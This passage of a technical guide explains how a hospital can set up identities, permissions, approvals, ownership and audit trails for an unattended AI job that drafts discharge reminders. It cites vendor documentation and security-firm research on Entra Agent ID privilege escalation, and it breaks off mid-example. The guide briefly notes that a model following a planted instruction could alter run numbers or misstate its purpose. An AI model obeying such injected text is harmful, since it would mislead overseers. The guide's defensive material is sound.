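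In the 2 a.m. example from Microsoft's batch-processing guide, the program passes the agent identity's identifier to a Microsoft component that obtains the tokens, and sets an option to request an application token instead of a user's. One sample function then retrieves the directory's users and processes them one by one. Another generates a report for each department. Microsoft tells developers to grant only the permissions the batch needs and to log what each agent processed.

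The sample needs some additions to serve as a model for the reminder job. If the batch fails, the code only writes an error to the console, so the nurse would still find an empty queue with no explanation. The guide recommends workload identity federation so that the program stores no secrets, but its prerequisites tell developers to create a client secret or certificate. Microsoft's instructions for the token exchange advise against client secrets for blueprints in production.

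The blueprint's credential is the greater risk because it can get an exchange token for any agent identity beneath the blueprint. The program chooses the identity by supplying an identifier that isn't secret. If the hospital's outpatient, maternity and diabetes reminder jobs share a blueprint, someone who steals its credential can act as all three. Separate identities still keep the jobs' permissions apart and make the log clearer during normal operation, but they offer much less protection once someone has that credential.

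The security firm Compass Security confirmed this arrangement in tests. Its tester could add a credential only to the blueprint, not to an individual agent identity, and concluded that a stolen blueprint credential may affect every identity under that blueprint. The tester also found that a blueprint's account in an organisation can always create new agent identities, even when the administration portal doesn't show that permission. New identities can inherit permissions that an administrator has approved for the blueprint. After a theft, the hospital would therefore have to disable the outpatient agent, remove the stolen credential from the blueprint and look for identities that nobody recognised.

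How much damage an attacker could do depends on what the agents are allowed to do. Microsoft blocks some powerful permissions for agent identities, but Compass Security could assign 944 of the 1,041 permissions it tried, including several it considered dangerous. It also found that inherited permissions don't appear when an administrator looks up the agent identity alone. Several kinds of administrator, as well as a blueprint's owner, can add a credential to the blueprint, so an attacker might not need to steal the existing one.

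Blueprints do, however, let an administrator disable all the reminder agents at once if the hospital discovers a fault in them, and staff have one credential to maintain instead of one for each clinic. A sensible compromise is to group jobs under a blueprint only if the hospital could tolerate losing control of them together. For example, a job that reads 140 discharge summaries shouldn't share a blueprint with a job that books meeting rooms.

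### Ping's two tokens for one agent

Ping Identity's *Configure an autonomous AI agent flow* also involves two tokens, but the agent has the same identity throughout. The example agent searches a web server's access logs for automated traffic. It first uses the client credentials grant to get a token with the scope `monitor-system` for its own basic operations. It then exchanges this token for one with the scopes `logs-read` and `logs-search` to use with the log application.

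The second token has a more specific purpose, but it isn't strictly narrower than the first, because its scopes weren't in the first token. An administrator limits those scopes by setting a separate list of permissions for this agent and this application. If the administrator leaves the list empty, the agent can request every scope the application has.

The exchange gives some protection if a thief gets only the first token, because that token can't read the logs and exchanging it for one that can requires the agent's secret. The exchange doesn't help if the secret leaks, since the agent sends the same secret in both steps. Both tokens last about an hour, roughly twelve times HL7's limit for tokens that access health records.

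In Ping Identity's example, the second token's subject and actor fields both contain the agent's identifier because no user is involved. If the agent were working for a person, the subject field would identify that person and the actor field would still identify the agent. Someone investigating an access therefore has to check the subject field to tell whether a user was involved.

The audience field is less dependable. In the example, it contains both the agent and the log application only because the administrator has turned on a setting. By default it contains only the agent, so the log application couldn't use it to confirm that the token was meant for that application.

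### Support in the Model Context Protocol

Many AI agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. An MCP server offers tools, such as one that looks up appointments, and an MCP client connects an AI application to them. If the hospital offered the reminder job's three tools through an MCP server, the job would need permission to use that server at 02:00.

The main MCP specification assumes that a user is there to approve access in a browser. McAdams (2025), in *Support OAuth client credentials flow in authorization*, noted that the original authorisation specification mentioned the client credentials grant but later revisions dropped it. That left developers with no standard way to connect an unattended program, and McAdams proposed restoring the grant.

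Model Context Protocol's *OAuth Client Credentials* is now an official extension, with a stable specification from July 2026, and lists scheduled background services among its uses. A program can authenticate with a signed assertion, which the project recommends, or with a client secret. The assertion must name the authorisation server's issuer identifier as its only audience, in line with the rule Jones and colleagues set out. The project warns that someone with a leaked secret can authenticate silently until the operator replaces it.

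Developers can use the extension through MCP's official TypeScript and Python libraries, which obtain and renew tokens automatically. The sample code also specifies which authorisation server issued the credentials, so the program won't send them to any other server. This precaution is useful when nobody is watching the job, since a misconfigured or malicious MCP server could otherwise direct it to send the credentials elsewhere.

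Ready-made applications have been slower to adopt client credentials. In July 2026, Model Context Protocol's *Extension Support Matrix* listed 11 client applications, including Claude, ChatGPT and Cursor, and showed no support in any of them. Volunteers maintain the list, so it may have missed some. Model Context Protocol has since added categories for frameworks and gateways, for which the July count is probably a poor guide. Most of the 11 were applications that people use directly, and their developers had less need for access without a user. The hospital's developers could write the reminder job with one of the libraries, but an existing chat or coding application may not be able to connect this way.

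Both sides have to support the extension, which is never active by default. Even then, the job's token only covers its access to the MCP server, which may use a different credential to reach the records system. If that credential belongs to the MCP server and can open every record, every job's requests will reach the records system under the same identity. The hospital would then depend on the MCP server to check each job's scopes and log which job made each request.

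## Who may set up a job, and what is recorded about it

A service identity limits what the reminder job can access, but whoever writes the job's instructions decides how it uses that access. Suppose a booking clerk may create scheduled jobs but may not open discharge summaries. He writes instructions asking for the name and diagnosis of everyone who left the psychiatric ward yesterday, and schedules the job for 03:00 under the reminder job's identity. The records system receives a valid token from a registered job and returns the summaries. If the clerk can read the work queue or the job's log, he can see the diagnoses without stealing a credential or being given access to the records by an administrator.

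Google Cloud warns of the same problem with ordinary automation. Someone who can modify an automated system may be able to use the permissions of its service account, even without the right to sign in as that account. *Best practices for using service accounts in deployment pipelines*, which covers systems that install new code automatically, calls such a system a "confused deputy" if somebody tricks it into doing something they are not allowed to do themselves.

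A person can misuse an AI job by writing a sentence of English, whereas misusing a pipeline usually requires writing code or changing its configuration. Defences against prompt injection wouldn't help if a clerk did this, because the clerk's text would be the job's actual instructions, not something hidden in a pasted letter.

### The right to attach a job to an identity

The usual protection is to separate the right to create a job from the right to run it under a particular identity. The clerk could then schedule jobs, but not under the reminder job's identity.

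On AWS, that identity is a role with its own permissions, which a service takes on while it works. The person who sets up a job names the role, which AWS calls passing the role. AWS's *Grant a user permissions to pass a role to an Amazon service* explains that the service then checks whether the person has the `PassRole` permission for that role. An administrator can limit this permission to approved roles and to one service, so the analyst could pass the reminder role only to the scheduler. The clerk's request would fail at set-up, before his job had read anything.

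For most services, a person passes the role once, not each time the job runs. An unattended job needs this because the analyst isn't there when it runs at 02:00. But if the hospital withdraws her `PassRole` permission in March, the job she set up in February keeps running. Someone has to find such jobs and decide what to do with each.

Google Cloud's equivalent permission is called `actAs`. According to Google Cloud's *Roles for service account authentication*, a person needs it in addition to permission to create the resource that will run the job. Google Cloud says several of its services used to skip this check, including its managed version of Airflow, a program for scheduling workflows. Airflow users could attach any service account in their project, even if they had no right to use any of them. Google acknowledges that this might have given people "elevated, non-obvious permissions".

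Google now requires these services to make the check, but it left the old behaviour in place for organisations whose users relied on it. An administrator who inherits an old project should find out which behaviour it has, and whether people hold `actAs` on the whole project or on individual service accounts. A project-wide grant covers every service account in the project, so Google Cloud recommends granting it on individual accounts.

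The Run As setting for scheduled workflows in Oracle's AI Data Platform requires two grants, and Oracle says one is easy to miss. The person configuring the job needs permission to use the service account's stored credential, and the service account needs its own permissions for everything the job touches, including that credential. The account appears in the configurer's menu only if she already has the right to use it. She can see which identity a job will use, and the run history shows which one it used.

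SQL Server Agent, the job scheduler in Microsoft's database software, can run each step of a job under a different identity, which Microsoft calls a proxy. Only system administrators can create or change proxies, but other authorised users can create steps that run under existing ones. A step without a proxy runs as the scheduler's own service account, and only system administrators can create such a step.

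The same division could work for the reminder job's tools. The tool that fetches summaries could not file drafts, and the tool that files drafts could not read records. This would limit the damage from a fault in either tool's code, but the model could still copy a diagnosis from a summary into a draft.

### Whether a job may have more access than its configurer

A separate right to attach jobs to identities still leaves open which identities each person should be able to choose. The strict rule is that nobody may attach a job to an identity with more access than they have. An older AWS post, *Granting Permission to Launch EC2 Instances with IAM Roles (PassRole Permission)*, recommended this. In its example, a user called Alice may use only two AWS services. If she could attach a more powerful role to a machine and then log in to it, she could make calls her administrator never intended to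 allow.

Google Cloud gives similar advice but accepts deliberate exceptions. It compares them to `sudo`, a Linux command that lets a user run a task with temporarily greater powers. Before making an exception, an administrator should ask what the person could access, whether that access is justified, and whether enough safeguards control its use. If she can't answer all three satisfactorily, she should offer a less privileged account.

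Under the strict rule, the clerk gains no new access by configuring the job, because he can already do everything it can do. But the rule can also lead an organisation to give people access they don't need. Suppose a contractor builds the reminder job. He has to know how discharge summaries are laid out, but he could test his instructions on invented ones. The rule would still require the hospital to let him read real patients' records before he could schedule the job.

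Glean objects to giving more people direct access for work that an agent could do with one narrow credential. Google Cloud points out that people who make changes through a pipeline may need only read access to the underlying systems, or none. AWS's *How to use the PassRole permission with IAM roles* treats it as normal for a program to have different permissions from its developer. AWS's current documentation is less strict than the older post. In it, AWS tells administrators not to let a person pass a role with more permissions than the administrators *want* that person to have, so administrators decide the limit.

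For the hospital, the exception seems better than giving the contractor access to patients' records, provided he can't approve it himself. The second approval should come from whoever is responsible for the discharge summaries. Another developer could check that the instructions work, but has no more authority than the contractor to grant access to the records.

The approver needs to see the instructions, the tools, the permission ceiling and where the output goes, which is easy to overlook. The contractor may be unable to open a summary but able to read the same text in a draft or a transcript of the run. Google Cloud notes, in discussing leaked credentials, that people who can't change a pipeline's configuration can often read its logs. A transcript of the reminder job could contain 140 discharge summaries, so it needs the same protection as the records.

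The approval should also cover one specific version of the job. *AZOWL AgentOps Task-Scoped Governance for Deployed Agent Applications* (Hong, 2026) tested a similar rule for individual actions. In one test of AZOWL, a system for assigning work to agents and recording what happens, the delivery address of a report changed after someone had approved it. AZOWL didn't send the report and asked for approval again under the same task number. A comparison application, built with the LangGraph toolkit, also stopped the delivery. Hong used invented data and mock services, with one run per condition, so the test shows that the check can work but not how reliably.

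### Changing the prompt, tools or model

The second approval does little good if the contractor can rewrite the instructions the next day. `PassRole` doesn't prevent this, because AWS checks it when someone creates a resource with a role or gives the resource a new one, but not when an edit keeps the same role. AWS says most organisations prefer to control who can modify the resource.

The hospital should treat any change to an AI job's prompt, tools or model as a change to a privileged program. Someone could add "if the summary is unclear, check the patient's earlier admissions" to the prompt, which would look like helpful advice to the model but would also lead the job to request records it had never requested before. A new version of a tool might return more data than the old one, and a new model might follow the same prompt differently.

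According to Google Cloud, a pipeline typically can't verify that the code and settings it picks up are trustworthy, so its security depends on who can submit changes and what reviews those changes must pass. People must also not be able to bypass those reviews by changing something outside the main code, such as a software package the pipeline downloads. Google Cloud's general rule is that the code's source should be at least as secure as the service account that runs the code.

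The reminder job's prompt needs the same protection. If the analyst keeps it on an intranet page that thirty colleagues can edit, any of them can change what the job does. She should keep it in a system that records every version, and the hospital's program should load only the approved version.

The model is harder to control because an outside company may run it. Hong distinguishes the model that a configuration requests from the one that responds. An investigator needs evidence from the run itself to tell which version responded, and providers don't always supply that evidence. The reminder job should log the version it requested and any version the provider reports.

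The hospital can't safely exempt edits that look minor from review, because a small change in wording can have a surprising effect on a language model. A reviewer could run the old and new prompts on the same set of invented summaries and compare the drafts. This won't catch everything, but it may reveal more than reading the two prompts side by side.

### Administrators who can get round the check

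A right to attach is useful only if people can't get the same access through another administrative power. In 2026, two security firms described such powers in Microsoft's Entra Agent ID.

Compass Security examined who could change a blueprint, which holds the credential for a group of agents. It ran about 460 tests with different roles and permissions, and 60 of the attempted actions succeeded. A blueprint's owner could make every change it tried. Someone who adds a credential to a blueprint can act as its agents without changing a prompt or schedule, so a review of prompts and schedules wouldn't detect the new credential.

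In one demonstration, an agent had permission to assign administrative roles, and the blueprint's owner used that permission to obtain the highest role in the directory. The reminder agent would give its blueprint's owner much less access. Compass Security did the research in about two weeks and cautions that the behaviour may change.

"Owner" is a technical role here, and it doesn't necessarily belong to the person who answers for the job. If the hospital gave it to the head of outpatient nursing because the title seemed to fit, an attacker who took over her account could act as the job. (Entra also has sponsors, who had almost no technical control in these tests.)

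Silverfort's *Agent ID Administrator scope overreach* examines an administrator role that Microsoft created for managing agents. Silverfort, which sells identity-security software, found that someone with this role could also take control of service identities unrelated to agents. It suggests this happened because Entra builds agent identities on the same kind of object as other software identities, so a permission for managing agents also worked on the others. A hospital might have given a colleague the role to look after the reminder job and unknowingly let them control its backup software. Silverfort demonstrated the problem with a test account and said the role was not yet widely used.

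Silverfort says it reported the problem on 1 March. Microsoft confirmed the behaviour on 26 March and by 9 April had completed a fix that stops the role from managing the owners of non-agent identities. Microsoft also paid a bounty and agreed to correct the administration portal, which hadn't marked the role as privileged even though the documentation did.

The role is still powerful within Agent ID. In Compass Security's tests, whose output dates from late May, the role allowed every change the firm tried on a blueprint. The hospital should treat anyone with this role, and any blueprint owner, as someone who can act as the job.

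### The configuration record

When something goes wrong, the hospital needs to know what it had approved and who was involved. A configuration record collects this in one place. For the reminder job, it might look like this:

```
Record          discharge reminders, revision 7
Configurer      informatics analyst (name, staff number)
Approver        health records manager (name, staff number),
                9 March 2026
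Owner           head of outpatient nursing (name, staff number)
Prompt version  12, with its digest
Model           exact version; no automatic upgrades
Tools           fetch-summaries 2.1
                find-appointments 1.4
                file-draft 3.0
Schedule        02:00 daily
Identity        discharge-reminder-job
Ceiling         read the previous day's discharge summaries;
                read those patients' appointments;
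                add drafts to the outpatient queue
Expiry          9 September 2026
```

The record includes people's names because a different person may hold the same post by the time somebody investigates. The digest is a short code that a program calculates from the text of the prompt, so changing the text changes the digest. At 02:00, the hospital's program can compare the digest of the prompt it has loaded with the one in the record, and stop if they differ. The program should check the tools' code in the same way, since someone could change a tool without changing its version number.

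The ceiling in the record is only a description. The records system and the authorisation server enforce the actual limits, so if an administrator grants an additional scope without updating the record, the job can use it. Someone should compare the record with the live permissions from time to time. The authorisation server should also enforce the expiry date by refusing to issue tokens after 9 September until somebody renews the job, and the hospital's program should notify a person that the job has stopped.

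The job's identity must not have permission to edit the job's record. The hospital should also keep old revisions of the record, because an investigator needs the one that was in force on the night being investigated.

A cloud provider's logs can help verify the record, but they don't replace it. AWS doesn't create a log entry for `PassRole`, because it is a permission and not an action. AWS explains that to find out who attached a role, an investigator has to look for the event in which somebody created or modified the job. That event can confirm who attached the reminder role, but it won't show why the health records manager thought the job should have it.

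### Tracing one wrong reminder

Suppose a patient rings the hospital because a reminder told her to book a cardiology appointment, although she already has one. The analyst looks up the patient in the records system's log and finds this line from 18 March:

```
02:06:14  discharge-reminder-job  search Appointment
          patient 48213  run 2611
```

The run number can be used to find the job's log. Run 2611 used revision 7 of the configuration. The log shows that the model searched for appointments at a clinic called "Cardiology" and found none. The patient's appointment was at the "Heart Centre", the new name for the same clinic.

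Revision 7 of the record shows that the analyst introduced version 12 of the prompt and the health records manager approved it on 9 March. The previous version had the model fetch all of a patient's future appointments. Version 12 limited the search to the clinic in the summary so that the job would read less about each patient, but neither the analyst nor the manager noticed the change's side effect. The hospital can now correct the prompt and check every run under revision 7 for other patients who received the wrong reminder.

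This works only if the run number reaches the records system. Google Cloud suggests sending it with each request, either in a field for the request's reason or in the text that identifies the calling program. If the records system has nowhere to store it, the job can instead log any identifier that the system returns for each request. The hospital's program, not the model, should add the run number, because the model might copy it incorrectly or follow a planted instruction to change it.

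The two logs also have to last long enough. By default, Google Cloud keeps records of data access for less time than records of administrative changes. The reminder job mostly reads data, so the entries the analyst needs would be deleted first. She should set the same retention period for the records system's log, the job's log and the configuration record.

Hong ran a similar trace on a working computer, for a job that read an equipment inventory. A single task number linked the original request to the program that picked it up, the tool call, and a receipt that the central service had checked. The files on the computer also matched those on the central service, and the job returned eight items. Runs with two earlier versions of the software had failed, one with a model error and the other before the model started. Even after the successful run, a missing file stopped the first attempt to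 collect the evidence, so the hospital should practise a trace before it needs one.

AZOWL keeps separate records for permission to submit a task, the program currently assigned to it, any approval, and evidence that the action took place. The reminder job's records should make the same distinctions. Neither an approval nor a run marked "completed" proves that a draft reached the queue, so the analyst needs confirmation from the queue itself.

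A log entry in the job's name can also hide the fact that a person ran it. Suppose the analyst runs the job by hand to test it. If she uses a copy of its key, the records system can identify only the job, and Google Cloud warns that there is no reliable way to tell who used such a key. If she signs in as herself and then temporarily acts as the job's service account, Google Cloud can log both identities, although an administrator may need to turn on extra logging for some services.

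### What the token should say about people

An access token can also contain both identities. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) sets out a standard way for a program to exchange one token for another, including when it acts for somebody else. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, an internet draft, explains that when one party acts for another, the `sub` (subject) field identifies the party that gave the authority, and a second `sub` inside the `act` (actor) field identifies the party using it.

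If the analyst asks an assistant to look up an appointment during the day, the assistant's token might contain:

```
sub   informatics-analyst
act   { sub: appointment-assistant }
```

The reminder job's token needs only one of these fields:

```
sub   discharge-reminder-job
```

The job uses its own authority, so it doesn't need an `act` field. Ping Identity's autonomous agent has its own identifier in both fields, which is redundant but accurate.

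The analyst's name shouldn't appear in the `act` or `sub` field of the reminder job's token. In `act`, it would mean that she was making the requests at 02:06, when she was asleep. In `sub`, it would mean that the job was using authority she had lent it, and a records system might then apply her permissions instead of the job's. Her role in configuring the job belongs in the configuration record.

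Not all systems handle these fields the same way, and the draft proposes a common format because this inconsistency forces organisations to rely on proprietary conventions. Longer chains are even harder to handle consistently. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Krishnan, Lopez and Addepalli, 2026) points out that the standard allows a token to list earlier actors but lacks common rules for checking the path between them. If the reminder job passed work to a second agent, the hospital couldn't assume that every system would interpret the list correctly.

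A developer might also want the token to state the job's intent, such as "find patients without follow-up appointments". The authorisation server's signature would prove that the server issued a token containing those words, but not that they were true. The text would come from the program or, worse, from the model, and a model following a planted instruction could still state the approved purpose. The text could help an investigator find requests that don't match it, but the records system shouldn't release data because of it.

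GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for running automated workflows, can attach a person's name to a scheduled run. According to a 2021 version of GitHub's *Events that trigger workflows*, GitHub sent notifications about these runs to whoever had last modified the cron syntax, the line that sets the timing. GitHub also assigns each run an actor, which for a scheduled run is generally a person, typically whoever last changed the schedule.

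That person is reasonable to notify, but calling them the "actor" is misleading. A colleague who moves the reminder job from 02:00 to 02:30 to avoid a backup may never have read the prompt. Under GitHub's approach, her name could appear on every later run, while the analyst who rewrote the prompt might not be named. Neither would have made the requests to the records system.

The data that GitHub passes to a scheduled workflow about its trigger does not identify a person who started the run. It originally contained only the timing, and GitHub (2022) added the repository, the organisation and, where available, the enterprise. An investigator who needs a name can look up who changed the prompt and who changed the schedule, but these may well be different people.

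## Naming an owner and keeping the ownership current

Whoever last changed the reminder job's schedule can explain the timing, and the analyst can explain the prompt. Neither is the right person to decide whether the hospital should keep sending these reminders. Organisations often use the word "owner" for all the people who look after a job, but the reminder job needs three different kinds of help:

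- The informatics analyst is the configurer. She knows why version 12 of the prompt searches one clinic at a time.
- A technical administrator in the IT department looks after the job's service identity. He replaces its keys and can find out why the authorisation server refused a token.
- The head of outpatient nursing is the owner. She decides whether the reminders justify having software read 140 discharge summaries a night, and she answers for that decision.

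In a small clinic, the analyst might do the administrator's work as well. She shouldn't also become the owner by default, because she would be judging the value of something she built, and she rarely sees what happens to the patients.

### Owners and sponsors in Microsoft Entra

Entra Agent ID divides the roles similarly but uses confusing names. Microsoft calls the technical administrator an "owner" and the person accountable for the agent's purpose a "sponsor". In Entra, the head of outpatient nursing should therefore be the reminder job's sponsor, and the administrator should be its owner.

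| | Sponsor | Entra owner |
|---|---|---|
| Who can have the role | People and some groups | People and software identities, but no groups |
| Mandatory at creation | Yes | No |
| Disable the agent, or delete it recoverably | Yes | Yes |
| Re-enable or restore the agent | No | Yes |
| Delete the agent permanently | No | Yes |
| Change credentials and settings | No | Yes |
| Change the list of sponsors | Yes | Yes |
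| Request access for the agent | Yes | Yes |

Microsoft's documentation has been contradictory about whether sponsors can re-enable an agent. According to Entra Diff's *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a third-party log of changes to that documentation, Microsoft now says they can't. The head of nursing could stop the reminder job without waiting for the IT department, but she would need an Entra owner or an administrator to start it again. This seems sensible for a job whose drafts can wait until the next day.

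Whoever creates an agent identity or blueprint must give it a sponsor, though the record that represents a blueprint within one organisation is exempt. When a signed-in person creates the identity through an application, Entra makes that person the sponsor unless they name someone else or hold an Agent ID administration role. The exception for administrators keeps them from becoming responsible for every agent they set up. When a program creates the identity with no user present, it must name at least one person or supported group as the sponsor.

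These rules ensure that a new agent has a sponsor, but not that the sponsor is suitable. If the analyst creates the reminder job's identity and leaves the sponsor field empty, it defaults to her own name and the entry looks complete. Microsoft's *Manage agent identities in your organization* adds that someone with the Agent ID Developer role who creates a blueprint becomes its Entra owner. The analyst could end up with all three roles without anyone deciding that she should. A program that creates agents could also assign unsuitable sponsors, for example by naming the same IT manager every time. It should take the sponsor's name from the job's configuration record.

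Entra also has "managers", who can request access for an agent's user account but can't change or delete the agent. Sponsors of that user account can't change it either. Microsoft recommends treating the sponsor of the agent identity as the main responsible person.

### When the analyst or the head of nursing leaves

Suppose the analyst resigns in June. The reminder job keeps running because it has its own identity. The hospital should remove her right to edit the prompt and any Entra ownership she has, and replace the job's key if she could have copied it. It should also appoint a new configurer before the prompt next needs changing. Otherwise, the job may work well for months, until a clinic changes its name and no one knows which instruction to correct.

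The head of nursing's departure is easier to miss. The drafts still arrive, but nobody decides whether the job should continue, and no particular person has to answer a patient's complaint about it. Such a job is called orphaned. The hospital could stop it, transfer it to someone else or let it continue.

GitHub disables a scheduled workflow when the last person to change its schedule leaves the organisation, a rule its documentation has described for some years. A colleague with the right to edit the code can reactivate the workflow by changing the schedule again. A current member of the organisation therefore has to act before the workflow resumes, although that person could change one digit without reading the rest. If the hospital copied the rule, the reminders could stop because a colleague who once rescheduled the reminder job to avoid a backup had resigned, and some patients might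 miss their follow-up.

In SuccessFactors, SAP's software for managing staff, a scheduled job has a "job owner" and a separate "job user". One customer removed most of a job owner's permissions and found that the job still ran. SAP's *Scheduled job behavior after removing job owner's permissions in scheduled job manager* explains that the job keeps running as long as the job user has the necessary permissions. The owner's permissions affect only other actions, such as cancelling the job or reading its details.

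Keeping a job's permissions separate from its owner's is sound design, but the job can then keep running after its named owner loses the permissions needed to inspect or cancel it. If the hospital removed the head of nursing's permissions when she changed departments, the job would keep reading patients' records under her name, even though she could no longer control it.

Microsoft prefers to transfer an agent's sponsorship to the sponsor's manager when the sponsor leaves. Its overview of agent governance says this happens "automatically", but an administrator must first add Microsoft's transfer task to a workflow for people who leave or change jobs. Microsoft also provides two tasks that email the manager and any co-sponsors. Help Net Security's *Microsoft Entra pushes passkeys, tightens identity security* (2026) listed the transfer among features reaching general availability by early June.

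A transfer gives the job a current sponsor, who may know nothing about it. The chief nurse could inherit the reminder job along with a dozen others she has never heard of. If the analyst was the sponsor by default, the job would pass to her manager in informatics, who is even further from the patients.

For the reminder job, a temporary transfer with a deadline is probably best. The chief nurse would become the owner on the day the head of nursing leaves, and would have 14 days to decide whether to keep the job, pass it on or stop it. If she did nothing, the hospital would disable the job on a weekday morning and tell outpatient staff to check discharges by hand. The deadline should depend on the job. A job that sends messages straight to patients should stop sooner, since nobody reviews its output, while one that warns doctors about dangerous laboratory results shouldn't stop until somebody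 has taken over the work.

An administrator can stop the job by following Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant*, which covers disabling one agent identity or a whole blueprint. For a single orphaned job, the hospital should disable only the identity, because other clinics' agents may depend on the blueprint. Deleting the identity would gain little at this stage and make a mistake harder to correct.

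It is hard to tell how common orphaned AI jobs are. Help Net Security's *SailPoint adds AI agent discovery, temporary access and compliance automation* (2026) cites a SailPoint survey in which 79% of enterprises ran AI agents in production and 2% had deployed identity tools built for them. SailPoint sells such tools, and the article gives no sample size. The percentages also don't measure ownership, since an organisation could keep an accurate list of owners in a spreadsheet. The hospital can learn more by comparing the sponsors in its own directory with the current staff list.

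### Expiry dates, reconfirmation and inactivity checks

A resignation creates an entry in the staff records that can start a workflow. No such entry is created when the outpatient department stops reading the drafts, so the hospital also needs checks that don't depend on somebody leaving.

One way to keep the ownership current is to put an end date on the job's access. Entra can do this with an access package, a bundle of permissions that an agent receives together. As the end date approaches, Microsoft notifies the sponsor, who can request an extension if the hospital's policy allows one. The request may need a new approval, which for the reminder job should come from the health records manager. If the sponsor does nothing, the permissions in the package expire.

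This is a good default for a job that reads medical records, because access continues only if someone decides it should. But if the head of nursing is on holiday when the notice arrives, the reminders could stop even though everybody still wants them. A deputy should also receive the notice, early enough to get the approval.

With periodic reconfirmation, the owner confirms at intervals whether the job is still necessary, even if its permissions have no end date. In May 2026, a Microsoft employee told a customer on an event page (Emily_Perina, 2026) that organisations could require such reviews but that "they're handled manually" for now. Microsoft has since added lifecycle policies for agent identities. According to Entra Diff, an administrator can use them to require periodic reconfirmation and a minimum number of sponsors, monitor inactivity, and set a grace period before Entra acts.

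Agent ID itself is generally available, but these policies were still in preview on 29 October 2026, according to Bradley (2026), in *Microsoft offers free clean-up for inactive Agent IDs*. They came with no service-level agreement, and Microsoft didn't recommend them for production. Bradley nevertheless advises organisations to turn on the free default policy, which deals only with inactivity. It works on a fixed timetable:

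1. After 60 days without activity, Entra notifies the agent's owners and sponsors.
2. After 90 days, it disables the identity.
3. After 455 days, it deletes the identity.

Administrators can't change these periods, but they can exclude particular agents and add fallback addresses for notices about agents with no owner or sponsor. The fallback addresses are useful because an agent that had a sponsor when it was created may not have one later.

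The policy would do nothing about an orphaned reminder job, because the job signs in every night and so never looks inactive, even if the head of nursing left a year ago and the nurses delete every draft unread. An inactivity check finds identities that nothing uses, which are worth removing because an attacker could use one without anybody noticing. STIG Viewer's *Microsoft Entra ID must automatically disable accounts after a 35-day period* (2025), part of a checklist for US military systems, gives this reason for limiting inactivity on Entra accounts to 35 days, much less than the policy's 90.

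Even 90 days is too short for some legitimate jobs. Suppose another job prepares flu vaccination invitations each September. Entra would disable its identity in December, and the job would fail the following September unless somebody had read the notices. Excluding the job from the policy would fix this but also remove the check. To replace the check, the hospital could set the job's access to end shortly after each year's run, so that somebody has to renew it before the next one.

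### When the evidence for an approval no longer applies

An approval's age is only a rough guide to whether it still makes sense. Suppose the health records manager approved the reminder job in March because the analyst had tested it on 200 invented summaries and found no draft for the wrong patient. In May, the model's provider withdraws the version the analyst tested, and the hospital switches to a newer one. The approval lasts until September, so for four months the job could run under an approval based on tests of a different model.

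Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes making an agent's authority depend on the evidence that justifies it. A piece of evidence *e* counts at time *t* only if it passes two tests:

```
Valid(e, t)  and  Applicable(e, X_t)
```

`X_t` is the current state of the agent and its surroundings, including its model, prompt and tools. The March test results are still valid in May, because the analyst ran the tests properly and nobody has altered the results. But they don't apply to the new model, so they no longer support the claim that the job drafts reminders for the right patients. The hospital's policy then determines how much authority the remaining evidence justifies, up to the permission ceiling.

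The job's authority could shrink without disappearing. The policy might let the new model read invented summaries and write to a test queue, but not read real patients' records. If the analyst repeats the tests and the results are good, the job regains its earlier authority. Evidence can also stop applying when the job hasn't changed. In Shajari's example, a severe market disruption invalidates the assumptions behind a trading agent's tests, and the agent might then be allowed only to make recommendations. For the reminder job, a new template for discharge summaries could have a similar effect.

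Shajari also deals with actions an agent has been authorised to take but hasn't completed. Each change in the agent's authority gets a new number, called an epoch. A trade approved under epoch 41 might be waiting in a queue when the agent's trading limit falls and epoch 42 begins. The system that places the order should reject the trade, and the agent would need authorisation under the new limit. An ordinary access token doesn't provide this safeguard, because it can keep working until it expires.

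The evidence for this design is limited. Shajari tested it in controlled trading scenarios with a simulated broker and doesn't claim to have shown that it prevents harm in other fields. The design also relies on people to record what each piece of evidence depends on. If a provider changed a model without changing its version name, the hospital might have no reason to look at the tests again.

The hospital could get much of the benefit more simply by linking each set of test results in the configuration record to the model, prompt and tool versions that the analyst tested. The program's nightly check against the record would then also catch an untested version. The hospital could treat a change of owner the same way. The health records manager approved the job partly because someone would answer for it, so if that person left, the approval would need to be reviewed.

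### Whether a named owner is only a formality

A sceptic might say that all this gives the hospital someone to blame but no more control over the job than before. The head of outpatient nursing didn't write the prompt and can't read the code. Twice a year she gets an email asking whether the job is still necessary, and she clicks "yes" because the nurses haven't complained.

Naming a sponsor does little good if the sponsor is only a name in a directory. Entra can check that a sponsor exists, but not that the sponsor understands the job. Laws that require an organisation to assign oversight have the same weakness if the organisation treats the assignment as a form to fill in.

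An owner needs to know which records the job reads, what it does with them, and what happens to patients if it makes mistakes or stops, but she doesn't need to understand token exchanges. The prompt is a page of plain English, so she can read what the analyst asked the model to do, which she probably couldn't do with an ordinary script. Reading the prompt won't tell her how well the model follows it, so the reconfirmation email should include some results, such as how many drafts the nurses discarded and why. It should also include a few patients for whom the job wrote no reminder, because patients the job missed don't appear in the nurses' queue.

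The head of nursing also needs to be able to stop the job. Microsoft gives sponsors a page in their account portal where they can disable an agent. She should try this once on a weekday, with an administrator ready to re-enable the job, so that she knows where the button is in an emergency. Permission in the software may not be enough if her superiors have promised the board that the job will save money. She needs to know that she may stop it first and explain afterwards.

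If nobody in the outpatient department can meet these conditions, the hospital doesn't yet have an owner for the job and shouldn't run it on real patients. Naming a more senior person as owner wouldn't help.

Making a group responsible can reduce the dependence on one person. Microsoft allows up to 100 sponsors for an agent identity, including up to five groups. It accepts Microsoft 365 groups with a fixed list of members, and dynamic groups, whose membership follows a rule such as "everyone in the outpatient department". It doesn't accept security groups with a fixed list of members, or any group that can receive administrative roles.

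Every member of a sponsoring group gets the sponsor's rights. If the group contains forty outpatient nurses, any of them can disable the reminder job or change its sponsors, and so can an attacker who takes over one of their accounts. Each nurse might also assume that a colleague has answered the renewal notice. It is better to name the head of nursing individually as the sponsor and add a group of two or three deputies who know the job. If that group is dynamic, the administrator should check its membership after a reorganisation, because renaming a department could empty the group.

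## Limiting the job's permissions before it runs

The head of nursing can stop the reminder job in the morning, but a run that went wrong at 02:06 will be over by then. The permissions the job started with largely determine how much could have gone wrong.

WorkOS's *Your AI agent shouldn't inherit your admin's permissions* (2026), a post from a company that sells sign-in and permission software, has a compact rule for working these out. Let *U* be the set of things a user may do, and *C* the agent's permission ceiling:

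```
agent acting for a user     U ∩ C
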